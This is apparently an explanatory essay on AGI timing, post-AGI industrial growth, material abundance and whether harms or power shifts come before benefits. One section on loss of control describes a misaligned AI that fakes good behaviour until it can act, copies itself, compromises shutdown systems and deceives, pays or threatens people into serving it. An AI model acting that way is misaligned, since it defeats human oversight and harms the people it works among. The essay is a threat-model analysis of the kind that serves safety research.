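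Rejuvenation could also come before superintelligence. If people could expect to live 1,400 years either way, superintelligence would add nothing to their lifespan, and no risk would be worth taking to extend it. Superintelligence could still make life better, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching it eventually even if nobody died any more, provided safety kept improving. But people would lose much less by waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI is ready and carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years at today's death rates and 6.3 years if rejuvenation has already arrived. With rejuvenation and a lower discount rate, the best pause is almost 15 years.

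Even a credible promise of rejuvenation would change how many deaths we should expect from delaying AGI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch AGI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now, since the last 45 years would add only as many as four and a half years do today.

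He thinks AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce death rates much in a short time, because treatments must go through trials and then reach people all over the world. If death rates do change sharply around the time AGI arrives, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for example because of new biological weapons or a major war.

The main criticism of his framework is that it leaves out much of what people care about. In the discussion under the paper, Jan Kulveit points out that most people want their children to have good lives and do not want the world to end, and that counting their own remaining years captures neither concern. Another critic, habryka, says that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If only the present generation counts, and only AI can save it from death, then it should gamble nearly everything on AI. By the same reasoning, habryka argues,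 earlier generations should have risked human extinction for any slim chance of immortality, and if they had, there might be nobody alive today.

Bostrom answers that he does not think this is the correct view, all things considered. He wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies, and he left the interests of future generations for another paper. Other commenters think most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. But someone can care less about future people and still think it would be a great loss if they never existed. If there might be very many of them, their interests could outweigh the 1,400 years even if each person were given only a small weight.

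Another commenter objects that the model has only two outcomes, long life and death. It leaves out the possibility that a few people use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. With ageing cured, both the rulers and their subjects could then live for centuries.

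## How soon could material abundance arrive?

Material abundance requires factories, power stations and homes, whereas a longer life might require only a pill. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). At the usual growth rate of 3 to 4 percent a year, a tenfold rise would take about 60 to 80 years. An industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves, might shorten this to about a decade.

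### Why factories would speed up after research

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because AI will automate thinking before physical work. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than manual work does. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings already show how people do office jobs, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Office tasks also happen entirely on computers, so AI doesn't have to handle objects that can get stuck, spilled or dropped.

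Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to be slower than the intelligence explosion. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI software doubles in a year or less. For robots, they guess that a doubling would take one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions of them.

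### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could monitor their work and advise them in real time. The AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large building projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early if people were willing to work under constant surveillance.

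They estimate that this stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Output would roughly double if average workers became as productive as the best ones, triple if all companies were run as well as the best, and double again if office workers who had lost their jobs switched to manual work. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to 10.

If that were right, the world could come close to material abundance before robots did much of the work. But twice as many builders would need twice as many tools and far more bricks, which AI advice doesn't supply. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a much smaller gain from better management. A factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average factory, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of that gap, which would raise the average factory's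 output by roughly a sixth.

In the second stage, robots take over physical work until people are no longer needed for any of it. A network of factories would reproduce as a whole by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the atoms up. Small things can reproduce faster, as bacteria do, but nobody has built such machines, and material abundance does not require them.

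### How quickly could robots build more robots?

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it makes in a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. (The paper prints both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, because NIST's *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy* puts the value added at $2.9 trillion in 2025.) Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

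The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon run out of existing factories and have to build new ones, which takes a year or two, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

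The two results agree partly because of rough adjustments. The paper, a self-described rough research note, gives a first doubling time of about a year in its main text, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

Robots would probably become cheaper as factories made more of them. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Suppose robot costs follow the same pattern, and the time needed to double the number of robots starts at one year and falls in proportion to their cost. Nine doublings would then take 3.8 years instead of nine. The first tenfold increase would take 2.3 years instead of 3.3, so falling costs would speed up growth after abundance more than they would speed up its arrival.

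### What input-output tables add

Binder's estimate uses much more data. It draws on the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and on records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

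A one-industry economy shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Suppose it makes 100 units of goods a year with equipment worth 80 units. Production uses up 45 units as materials and power, and 5 more replace worn-out equipment. The other 50 units can go to people or into new equipment. In general, output grows at the rate

g = s × (1 − a − d)/k,

where a is the share of output used up in production, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, k the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and s the share of the remainder that the economy reinvests. The doubling time is 0.69/g. If this economy reinvests everything, it grows at 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent a year, and doubles in about 13 months. If it reinvests half, doubling takes about 27 months.

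Binder solves the same problem for all industries at once. He looks for the mix that lets every industry grow at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with 2017 methods. Today's economy can't do this because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

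The robots and computers that replace workers cost little compared with everything else. But if their cost rose tenfold and factories ran as many hours as they do now, the doubling time would lengthen from about 15 months to just over two years, according to Binder's figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. That seems like a significant slowdown, although Binder writes that it would not be.

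### Construction delays and consumption

A half-built factory produces nothing. If new equipment starts work only after a delay of L years, the growth rate falls from r to the g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL).

If an economy would double in about 10 months without construction delays, a half-year delay would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months, and a two-year delay would lengthen it to 22 months. The faster an economy is growing, the more output it loses during a delay. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks the economy would still double in well under two years with construction delays included.

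Binder also considers changing production methods. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save labour, but robots would make labour cheap, so an old steel mill with more workers and fewer machines might be a better model. Factories without people would need no offices, and vehicles would need no driver's cab. He estimates that changes like these would lead to doubling times of four to eight months.

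People would want some of the output for themselves. According to Binder, if the economy reinvested half of it, both total output and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months. He thinks the share reinvested might be higher, because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. That would speed up total growth but leave less for people to consume at first.

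### A slow start and higher prices

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how quickly that mix could change. He uses energy production as a proxy for the whole economy because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital. If half of output is saved and the construction delay is half a year, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, and the number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions in a few years.

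Tearing down buildings for their materials would save a few months at most. Most buildings are homes, shops and offices, which people still use and which contain little that a robot factory needs.

The model assumes a planner who always chooses the best investments, and factories that run day and night from the start. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, and the first automated construction crews would have a lot to learn. On the other hand, companies might have built many of the necessary factories before AI could do every job. Binder mentions both possibilities but does not model them.

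Households might at first have to pay more for physical goods. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers once automated factories become hugely profitable. A manufacturer that could make either washing machines or robot parts would make the robot parts. Factories might also hire more people while the boom lasted.

His model keeps consumption from falling below today's level, but a market would not guarantee that. Even during record industrial growth, someone who had lost an office job to AI might have less money just as cars and building materials became more expensive. One commenter on the series also expects interest rates to rise because investing in AI would be so profitable, which could leave people with falling wages unable to refinance their debts.

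### How long would a tenfold rise take?

A tenfold rise requires 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). At 20 months per doubling, it takes 5.5 years, counted from the end of the build-out. The table compares this with other rates.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years for a tenfold rise (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder, nearly everything reinvested | 3.3 |
| 20 months | Binder, half reinvested | 5.5 |
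| 6 years | The latest doubling of the world's robots | 20 |
| 20 years | Economic growth of 3.5 percent a year | 67 |

The wait also includes the build-out. If that took 4.3 years and produced no extra goods for people, the total would be almost ten years. If output instead grew as in Binder's model, it would reach four times today's level after 6.6 years and ten times after another 2.2, for a total of just under nine years. Both results fit Binder's estimate that everyone could have a wealthy American's living standard within a decade or so of full automation.

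That estimate may be too short. People now consume about four fifths of output. If they consumed only half, a tenfold rise in output would give them about six times as many goods as today. Giving them ten times as many would require a 16-fold rise in output, or four doublings, which would take 6.7 years after the build-out. The estimate also starts from full automation, which could come years after AGI if robots prove difficult to develop.

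### Could a few human tasks hold everything up?

Binder argues that people freed from automated tasks could do any tasks that AI still can't do. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and he thinks AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then.

This answers the objection for a tenfold rise, as long as people can switch jobs. If only half of them could learn the remaining jobs, the limit would be tenfold. If one task in five still needed humans, the limit would be fivefold even if everyone could switch. Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion about the economy as a whole with their weak-links model.

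Chips may be harder to scale up than robots. A commenter on the first part of Binder's series thinks chip production could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder answers that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so investing more in them could make up for the delays. But he admits he has not studied chips in detail. Even if chips are a small share of the cost, they could still be slow to scale up if the only companies able to make a particular machine can't double their output quickly.

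### Energy, minerals and land

Binder does not expect a shortage of most minerals. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Copper supply would be tighter than most. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, miners would have to use ore so poor that each tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. For many purposes, manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is far more common.

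Oil would run short sooner. Building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. Binder estimates that if the economy ran on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants instead, output would take closer to two years than one to double, at today's costs.

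That could matter more than he suggests. If the two-year doubling time is based on the economy reinvesting everything, an economy that gave half its output to people would double only about every four years, and a tenfold rise would take about 13 years after the build-out. AI research could well make solar panels and batteries cheaper, which would shorten these times.

Robots could build towers or new towns, but they couldn't make more land beside a popular beach. As people grew richer, they would probably bid up the price of good locations, so a family could own ten times as many things and still be unable to afford a home on the street where it wanted to live.

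### Permits and human services

Binder, like Christiano, doubts that every government would refuse to allow the new factories. A country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that did not, so he expects regulation to delay the build-out but not stop it.

This argument is stronger for factories than for homes. A company can build a robot factory wherever it is allowed to and ship the robots, but a home has to be where someone wants to live. Factories abroad could make the walls and the kitchen cheaply, but the town council would still have to approve the building. Homeowners may also oppose construction that would lower the value of their homes. Housing could therefore stay scarce for years after furniture becomes almost free.

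Some services would remain expensive because people want a human to provide them. When productivity rises in factories but not in childcare, childcare becomes more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call cost disease. An evening's babysitting might one day cost as much as a new refrigerator. Binder agrees that cost disease would occur but points out that it does not limit how many machines the economy can build.

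### Why do economists expect so much less?

Most economists forecast growth far slower than annual doubling. Binder complains that they usually avoid the question by assuming AI will not improve much. His example is a Nobel laureate's widely cited forecast that AI will add about 1 percent to American output over ten years, which in effect assumes that AI stays at its 2023 level.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with outstanding forecasting records and members of the public about several scenarios. In the fastest, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people do. Even then, economists expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. Without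 assuming any scenario, they expected growth close to past trends, citing slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure.

The survey also found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about when it would arrive, so Binder's complaint does not explain most of the gap.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each side measures. Binder counts physical output, while economists measure its value in money, which rises less when prices fall. Official statistics correct for falling prices, but this is hard to do when new products replace old ones and the economy changes this quickly. The survey's fastest scenario also falls short of full automation, because AI beats humans at most tasks but not all. Binder says that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen.

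Even so, his calculation shows only how fast factories could expand if people allowed it and kept investing. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The economists' forecasts reflect the many ways people and institutions have slowed earlier technologies, but none of those technologies could build its own workers.

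### Who would own the output?

An economy could produce enough for everyone while many people stayed poor. Most people live mainly on wages, and full automation would move income from workers to the owners of robots, land and computers. Suppose output is 100 units today and workers receive 60. If output rose to 1,000 but workers' share fell to 5 percent, they would receive only 50.

The same growth would make sharing much easier. In the example, a 10 percent tax on 1,000 units would raise 100, as much as the whole economy produces today. Governments could pay every citizen a generous income and still leave the owners far richer than they are now. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect wealth to become more concentrated, with the richest tenth of American households owning 80 percent of it by 2050 in the fastest scenario. About 72 percent of the economists supported retraining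 for workers, which would help little if robots did every job better. Only 37 percent supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

One commenter on Binder's series argues that the economy can grow only as fast as people want more things, and asks who would buy a car every other day. Another replies that the owners could keep building factories for their own purposes, such as an arms race or a huge religious project. The economy would then grow without making most people richer, so even a yearly doubling of output would not show that abundance had arrived.

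Abundance for the whole world also requires sharing between countries. A family in a poor country without robot factories has no claim on the profits of factories elsewhere, and its own government may have nothing to tax. The country could buy cheaper imports, but many poor countries now pay for imports with cheap labour, which would have lost much of its value. Binder concludes that the biggest constraints on abundance would be political rather than physical.

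### Which kinds of abundance would come first?

Digital services could become abundant years before physical goods. Once a company has trained an AI tutor or lawyer, serving another customer takes only more computing. AI can already transcribe speech and do routine translation far more cheaply than people can. Films, games, software and personal advice could follow as AI improves, and none of them requires new construction near the customer.

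How soon abundance arrives depends partly on how much computing AI needs to do a person's work. Binder uses an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, which implies that one server with eight AI chips, at a full cost of about $425,000, could replace around 130 workers. But plausible estimates of that amount span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing as he assumes, the same server would replace only one or two people, and more chips and power stations would have to be built before everyone could have an AI tutor.

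After the early rise in prices, small manufactured items would probably be the first physical goods to become abundant, because factories can make them anywhere and ship them. Electricity would take longer because power stations are expensive to build, and new data centres and factories would compete with households for it. Food depends on energy, land and growing seasons, and robots that can harvest at night would still have to wait for crops to ripen. Housing would probably come last in places where permits and land are scarce.

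Past cost trends suggest a similar order. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the cost of computer hardware and similar goods halves with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, compared with 2 to 10 doublings for energy. If these trends continued, a tenfold rise in production would cut hardware costs by 60 to 90 percent, but energy costs by only about 20 to 70 percent. People could therefore have an excellent free tutor and a very cheap computer long before their rent or heating bills fell much.

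### Where do robots stand in late 2026?

Robot production is growing quickly from a very low level. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the Chinese company AgiBot, one of the largest makers, had built 20,000 in total by September.

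The exact number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a count of more than 40,000 from the head of another industry body. Counterpoint estimates that shipments nearly quadrupled from a year earlier.

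Prices are already low enough to matter if the robots become good workers. Unitree, another Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. If it did only a tenth as much useful work, it would need more than a year.

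So far, most humanoids do easier jobs. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that guide visitors and serve customers, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of 2026. Unitree sells many of its robots for research, education and entertainment. One project using robots in pharmacies has moved from a trial to daily operation. Some robots load machines and assemble parts in factories, but most factory and warehouse projects are still trials, and Counterpoint doesn't expect faster growth there until 2027. AI systems can also use simple robot arms to fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes, which are useful tasks but much easier than building a house.

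An industrial explosion would also need many new factories. American companies' yearly spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026).

At the rate of the first nine months, companies would ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that companies could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Reaching 10 million would require a 200-fold increase, which would take almost four years if production kept quadrupling annually. Theme parks and research laboratories will not buy that many, so growth on this scale depends on robots that can do ordinary factory work reliably.

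## Would harms and shifts of power come before the benefits, and can the order be changed?

The main argument for expecting harms before benefits is that many harms can skip the steps that delay benefits. New medicines, longer lives and cheap homes all have to wait for tests, permits or factories. A criminal can use AI to rob a bank without running tests, getting a permit or asking the bank's customers to agree. If AI became able to do great good and great harm on the same day, people would often feel the harm first.

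AI may also become good enough to do harm before it is good enough to bring benefits, because an attacker can fail often and still do damage. Nobody would buy bookkeeping software that worked one time in a hundred. But if an AI can break into one company in a hundred, an attacker who tries 500 companies has a better than 99 percent chance of getting into at least one, as long as the early failures don't warn the others.

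### Which steps can a harm skip?

| Effect | What it can skip | What it still has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Permission, factories, the victim's consent | Access to a capable AI; a way to turn a break-in into money or damage |
| Misuse of biology | Clinical trials, approval, mass production | Laboratory work, materials, skill |
| Job loss | The workers' consent; for office work, new factories | Reliable AI, employers' decisions, labour law |
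| Concentration of power | Customers, and often the public's approval | Chips or weapons; obedient officials and soldiers until machines can replace them |

Cyberattacks have the shortest lag, since an AI can test an attack on its own copy of a program within minutes. According to Binder, the American government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Some delay remains after a break-in, because a thief has to move the money somewhere the police can't recover it, and someone who wants to shut down a power station has to learn how its equipment works.

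Biological weapons would take longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress will make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise a weapon requires. It warns that a single release of an engineered disease could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. An attacker needs no factory, because the disease copies itself. But the attacker would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a computer alone can't establish how a new virus would spread. An attacker would therefore face the same slow experiments that delay medicines, but could stop much earlier, without finding out which doses are safe or who should avoid the product.

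Job loss usually comes at the same time as a benefit, but the benefit goes mostly to other people. Suppose AI replaces 1,000 bookkeepers who each earn $50,000 a year, and their employers pass on the whole saving to five million customers. The bookkeepers lose their salaries, while each customer saves $10 a year, which few will notice. Help for the bookkeepers comes later, because a parliament has to pass a law or another employer has to create a job.

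Power can shift before most people use AI for anything important, because a few well-placed users are enough. According to Davidson and colleagues, who gains depends on what drives the intelligence explosion. If better software is sufficient, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms gain most. Power might then be concentrated in one country or one company, whose leaders could use AI to stage a coup. If further progress needs better chips, countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, also have influence. If it needs many new factories, power spreads across the industrial world, and countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, have an advantage. Because software changes fastest, the most concentrated form of power would also come first.

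Fear of a technology can do harm before the technology exists. If a nuclear power expects its rival to develop a reliable missile defence, it may attack while it still has the advantage. If the defence is two years away, the danger of war begins two years before the invention. A fast takeoff would also give leaders less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

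### Could loss of control be the first large effect?

A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could take power without needing a licence or customers. Today developers look for bad behaviour and train the AI to stop. A more capable AI could realise this and behave well until it no longer had to, and some early experiments seem to show language models faking good behaviour in this way. By the time anyone noticed, the AI might have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is no widely agreed way to prevent this and that leading experts consider the risk substantial.

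If an AI takeover came soon after superintelligence, benefits that take longer to arrive, such as a cure for cancer, would be lost unless the AI chose to provide them. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 5 percent every year. A benefit that takes one year then has a 95 percent chance of arriving before a takeover, one that takes ten years has a 60 percent chance, and one that takes twenty years has a 36 percent chance. If instead all the danger came in the first few months, it would reduce the chance of every later benefit equally, and the order of the benefits would matter only if no takeover happened.

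A takeover might also come after many of the benefits. An AI that hides its aims has to be useful while it waits, so its owners might get several years of good research from it. It also depends on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. Until robots can supply these, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. It could instead get people to work for it by deceiving, paying or threatening them, which might not take long. But if it had to wait for robots, the industrial explosion would already be under way by the time it took over, and some of the new products might have reached households.

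Davidson and colleagues think a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because training a new model takes so long. A few months might be enough time to notice a problem, but far too little for a new drug to pass through trials.

People might seize power before AI does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a takeover is surely easier if the AI is helping people who already have power, so this danger should come first. That seems right if the AI obeys those people. But a misaligned AI might only pretend to obey, and then their takeover would be the first stage of its own, which they would not expect.

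The same paper also describes a slow loss of control, an idea it takes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. AI becomes better than people at running companies, public services and cultural life, and people voluntarily hand over one task after another. Those who refuse lose out to competitors. No single step looks like a takeover, but people end up with little influence. They lose control because the benefits came first and were too good to turn down. Loss of control could therefore come at the start or the end of the sequence, depending largely on whether an AI could defeat people before it had robots.

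### How well does the asymmetry hold up?

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and usually get it earlier. The companies that build the most capable systems can use them to search their own and their customers' software for weaknesses before releasing the systems. This head start does not last. Nielsen (2024) writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that a few years after a leading AI system appears, tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform it.

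People are exposed for as long as it takes to put a defence in place, minus the defenders' head start. Suppose defenders have a capability one year before attackers do. If companies can repair their software in three months, attackers find nothing to exploit. Far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air, are one defence against airborne disease. If installing them in most public buildings takes five years, people are exposed for four. So AI might favour defenders of modern software fairly soon, while hospitals with old computers and cities without protection against new diseases stay vulnerable for much longer. But work on the lamps could begin today, without waiting for AI.

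Other harms depend on factories, just as material abundance does. An industrial explosion could make nuclear arsenals many times larger, but only after mines, reactors and missile plants had grown. Weapons made by nanotechnology would probably come late, because nanotechnology itself would. Small drones are an exception because they need so little material. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. A home for every family would take many billions of tonnes. The same robot factories could therefore produce that many drones years before they produced abundance.

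Some benefits come as early as any harm. As soon as AI is good enough, a student can use it as a tutor, and other people can use it to get legal advice or write a small program for their shop. A patient can ask an AI about their symptoms long before a regulator lets it replace a doctor. AI persuasion, which many people fear, can also help. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

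New technologies have sometimes been used for weapons before peaceful purposes, and sometimes after. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied a public electricity grid. But a German factory began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air for fertiliser in 1913, and the same process supplied explosives only after the First World War began. War determined the order in both cases, because governments at war were willing to pay almost anything for weapons.

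The difference in timing is thus mostly between digital and physical effects. But early harms could be much larger than early benefits. Early benefits, such as advice and tutoring, improve many lives a little at first, while an epidemic, a war or a coup could ruin millions of lives within weeks. No equally large benefit comes that fast, except possibly advice that prevents one of these disasters, and nobody would recognize that as a benefit.

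### When would governments stop needing their citizens?

Automation could shift power away from citizens even if nobody planned it. Governments have always needed their citizens to pay taxes and to fight. Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable, because they have to listen to people who can withhold money and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people. If robots and AI did all the work, every government could rely on their output in the same way. He compares citizens to the horses that worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

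Full automation would also change the balance of power between countries. A country with a small population and an automated industry could build and operate more weapons than a much larger country without one. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. It would produce 2.3 times as much if output doubled every 20 months, and twice as much if output doubled every two years.

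Citizens could lose this hold on their governments well before abundance. Binder expects abundance about a decade after full automation, but workers would stop being needed as soon as automation was complete. The part of the hold that comes from taxes could weaken even earlier. Income and payroll taxes supply roughly four fifths of federal revenue in the United States, and if AI replaced many office workers, the government would have to rely more on a few very profitable companies. On the military side, fewer than 30 million people serve in the world's armed forces, and Binder's model reaches a similar number of robots within a few years. Those are factory robots, not soldiers, but a government that wanted an automated army could start building one before there was enough steel to house everybody.

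Citizens would not necessarily lose their rights at that moment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Elections, courts and constitutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, as long as the people who run them keep following the rules. But Norway still needs human taxpayers, police officers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed none of them. The police and the army may matter more than taxes, because a ruler who wants to cancel an election has to find people willing to enforce the decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that robots designed for total loyalty would remove that obstacle.

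Abundance could work in the other direction, since a ruler could give every citizen a comfortable life at little cost. The same paper notes that rising incomes have tended to make countries more democratic and wars less likely. But those incomes rose in economies that depended on their workers. If citizens lose their bargaining power before abundance arrives, they may share in it only as long as the ruler chooses.

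### Can people choose the order?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought people could rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He wanted vaccines, protective clothing and sensors to come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology to come before many countries could attack with it.

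Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, and still did in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk from both is 28 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 20 percent. But if nanotechnology came first and people used the extra years before superintelligence to halve its risk, the total would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), about the same as with superintelligence first.

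This preference does not imply that superintelligence should come as soon as possible. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, Bostrom considered the danger of waiting small compared with the danger of the transition itself. He therefore thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity in the long run, because it lets developers build superintelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and leaves more spare computing power for a sudden intelligence explosion. He also asked whether emulations of human brains should come before AI. Emulations might inherit human values, but they would also inherit human faults, and people would probably still face a second transition to AI. He concluded that the first transition would probably be safer but that the effect on total risk was unclear.

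In the summary, Kenzi Amodei objects that Bostrom may underestimate the danger of waiting. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may stop civilisations before they spread through space. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers could spread just as visibly as they would have, so AI takeover is probably not what stops them. That would suggest some other catastrophe comes before AI. Amodei's argument works only if the obstacle lies ahead of us, but the unlikely step may just as well have been the origin of life, which is behind us.

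Forethought more modestly proposes bringing forward AI tools that help people understand their situation and reach agreements. It considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence with today's institutions. Funders could pay for better tools, and governments could adopt them early. These could include systems that check arguments, make forecasts with a public record of success, or negotiate for rival countries and then delete the secrets they were given. Some obstacles are mundane. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing the rules on access would bring one benefit forward without new technology.

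### Competition, weak steering and side effects

Competition is the most obvious difficulty, since robot factories could move to wherever they were allowed. Binder points out that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting. Safety measures that slow growth have the same problem, because they give an advantage to whoever cares least about safety.

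But changing the order requires only a delay, which is easier to achieve than a permanent ban. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mainly by making them expensive to develop. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, and under American pressure it has restricted its sales to China since 2018. Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. If a defence takes five years to install, even a ban that fails after six years lasts long enough. Delays work best where a few companies control an essential input, so they suit advanced chips much better than a virus or software that someone has already copied.

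Deciding which technologies to promote is also hard. Even a defensive technology like a missile shield can make a country more likely to attack first, because the country no longer fears retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, but they might also help governments control people. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone designs it very carefully. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote also included superintelligence, and Nielsen suspected that few people would include it by 2024. Nielsen also questions the assumption that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology exist, since it might help attackers more than defenders.

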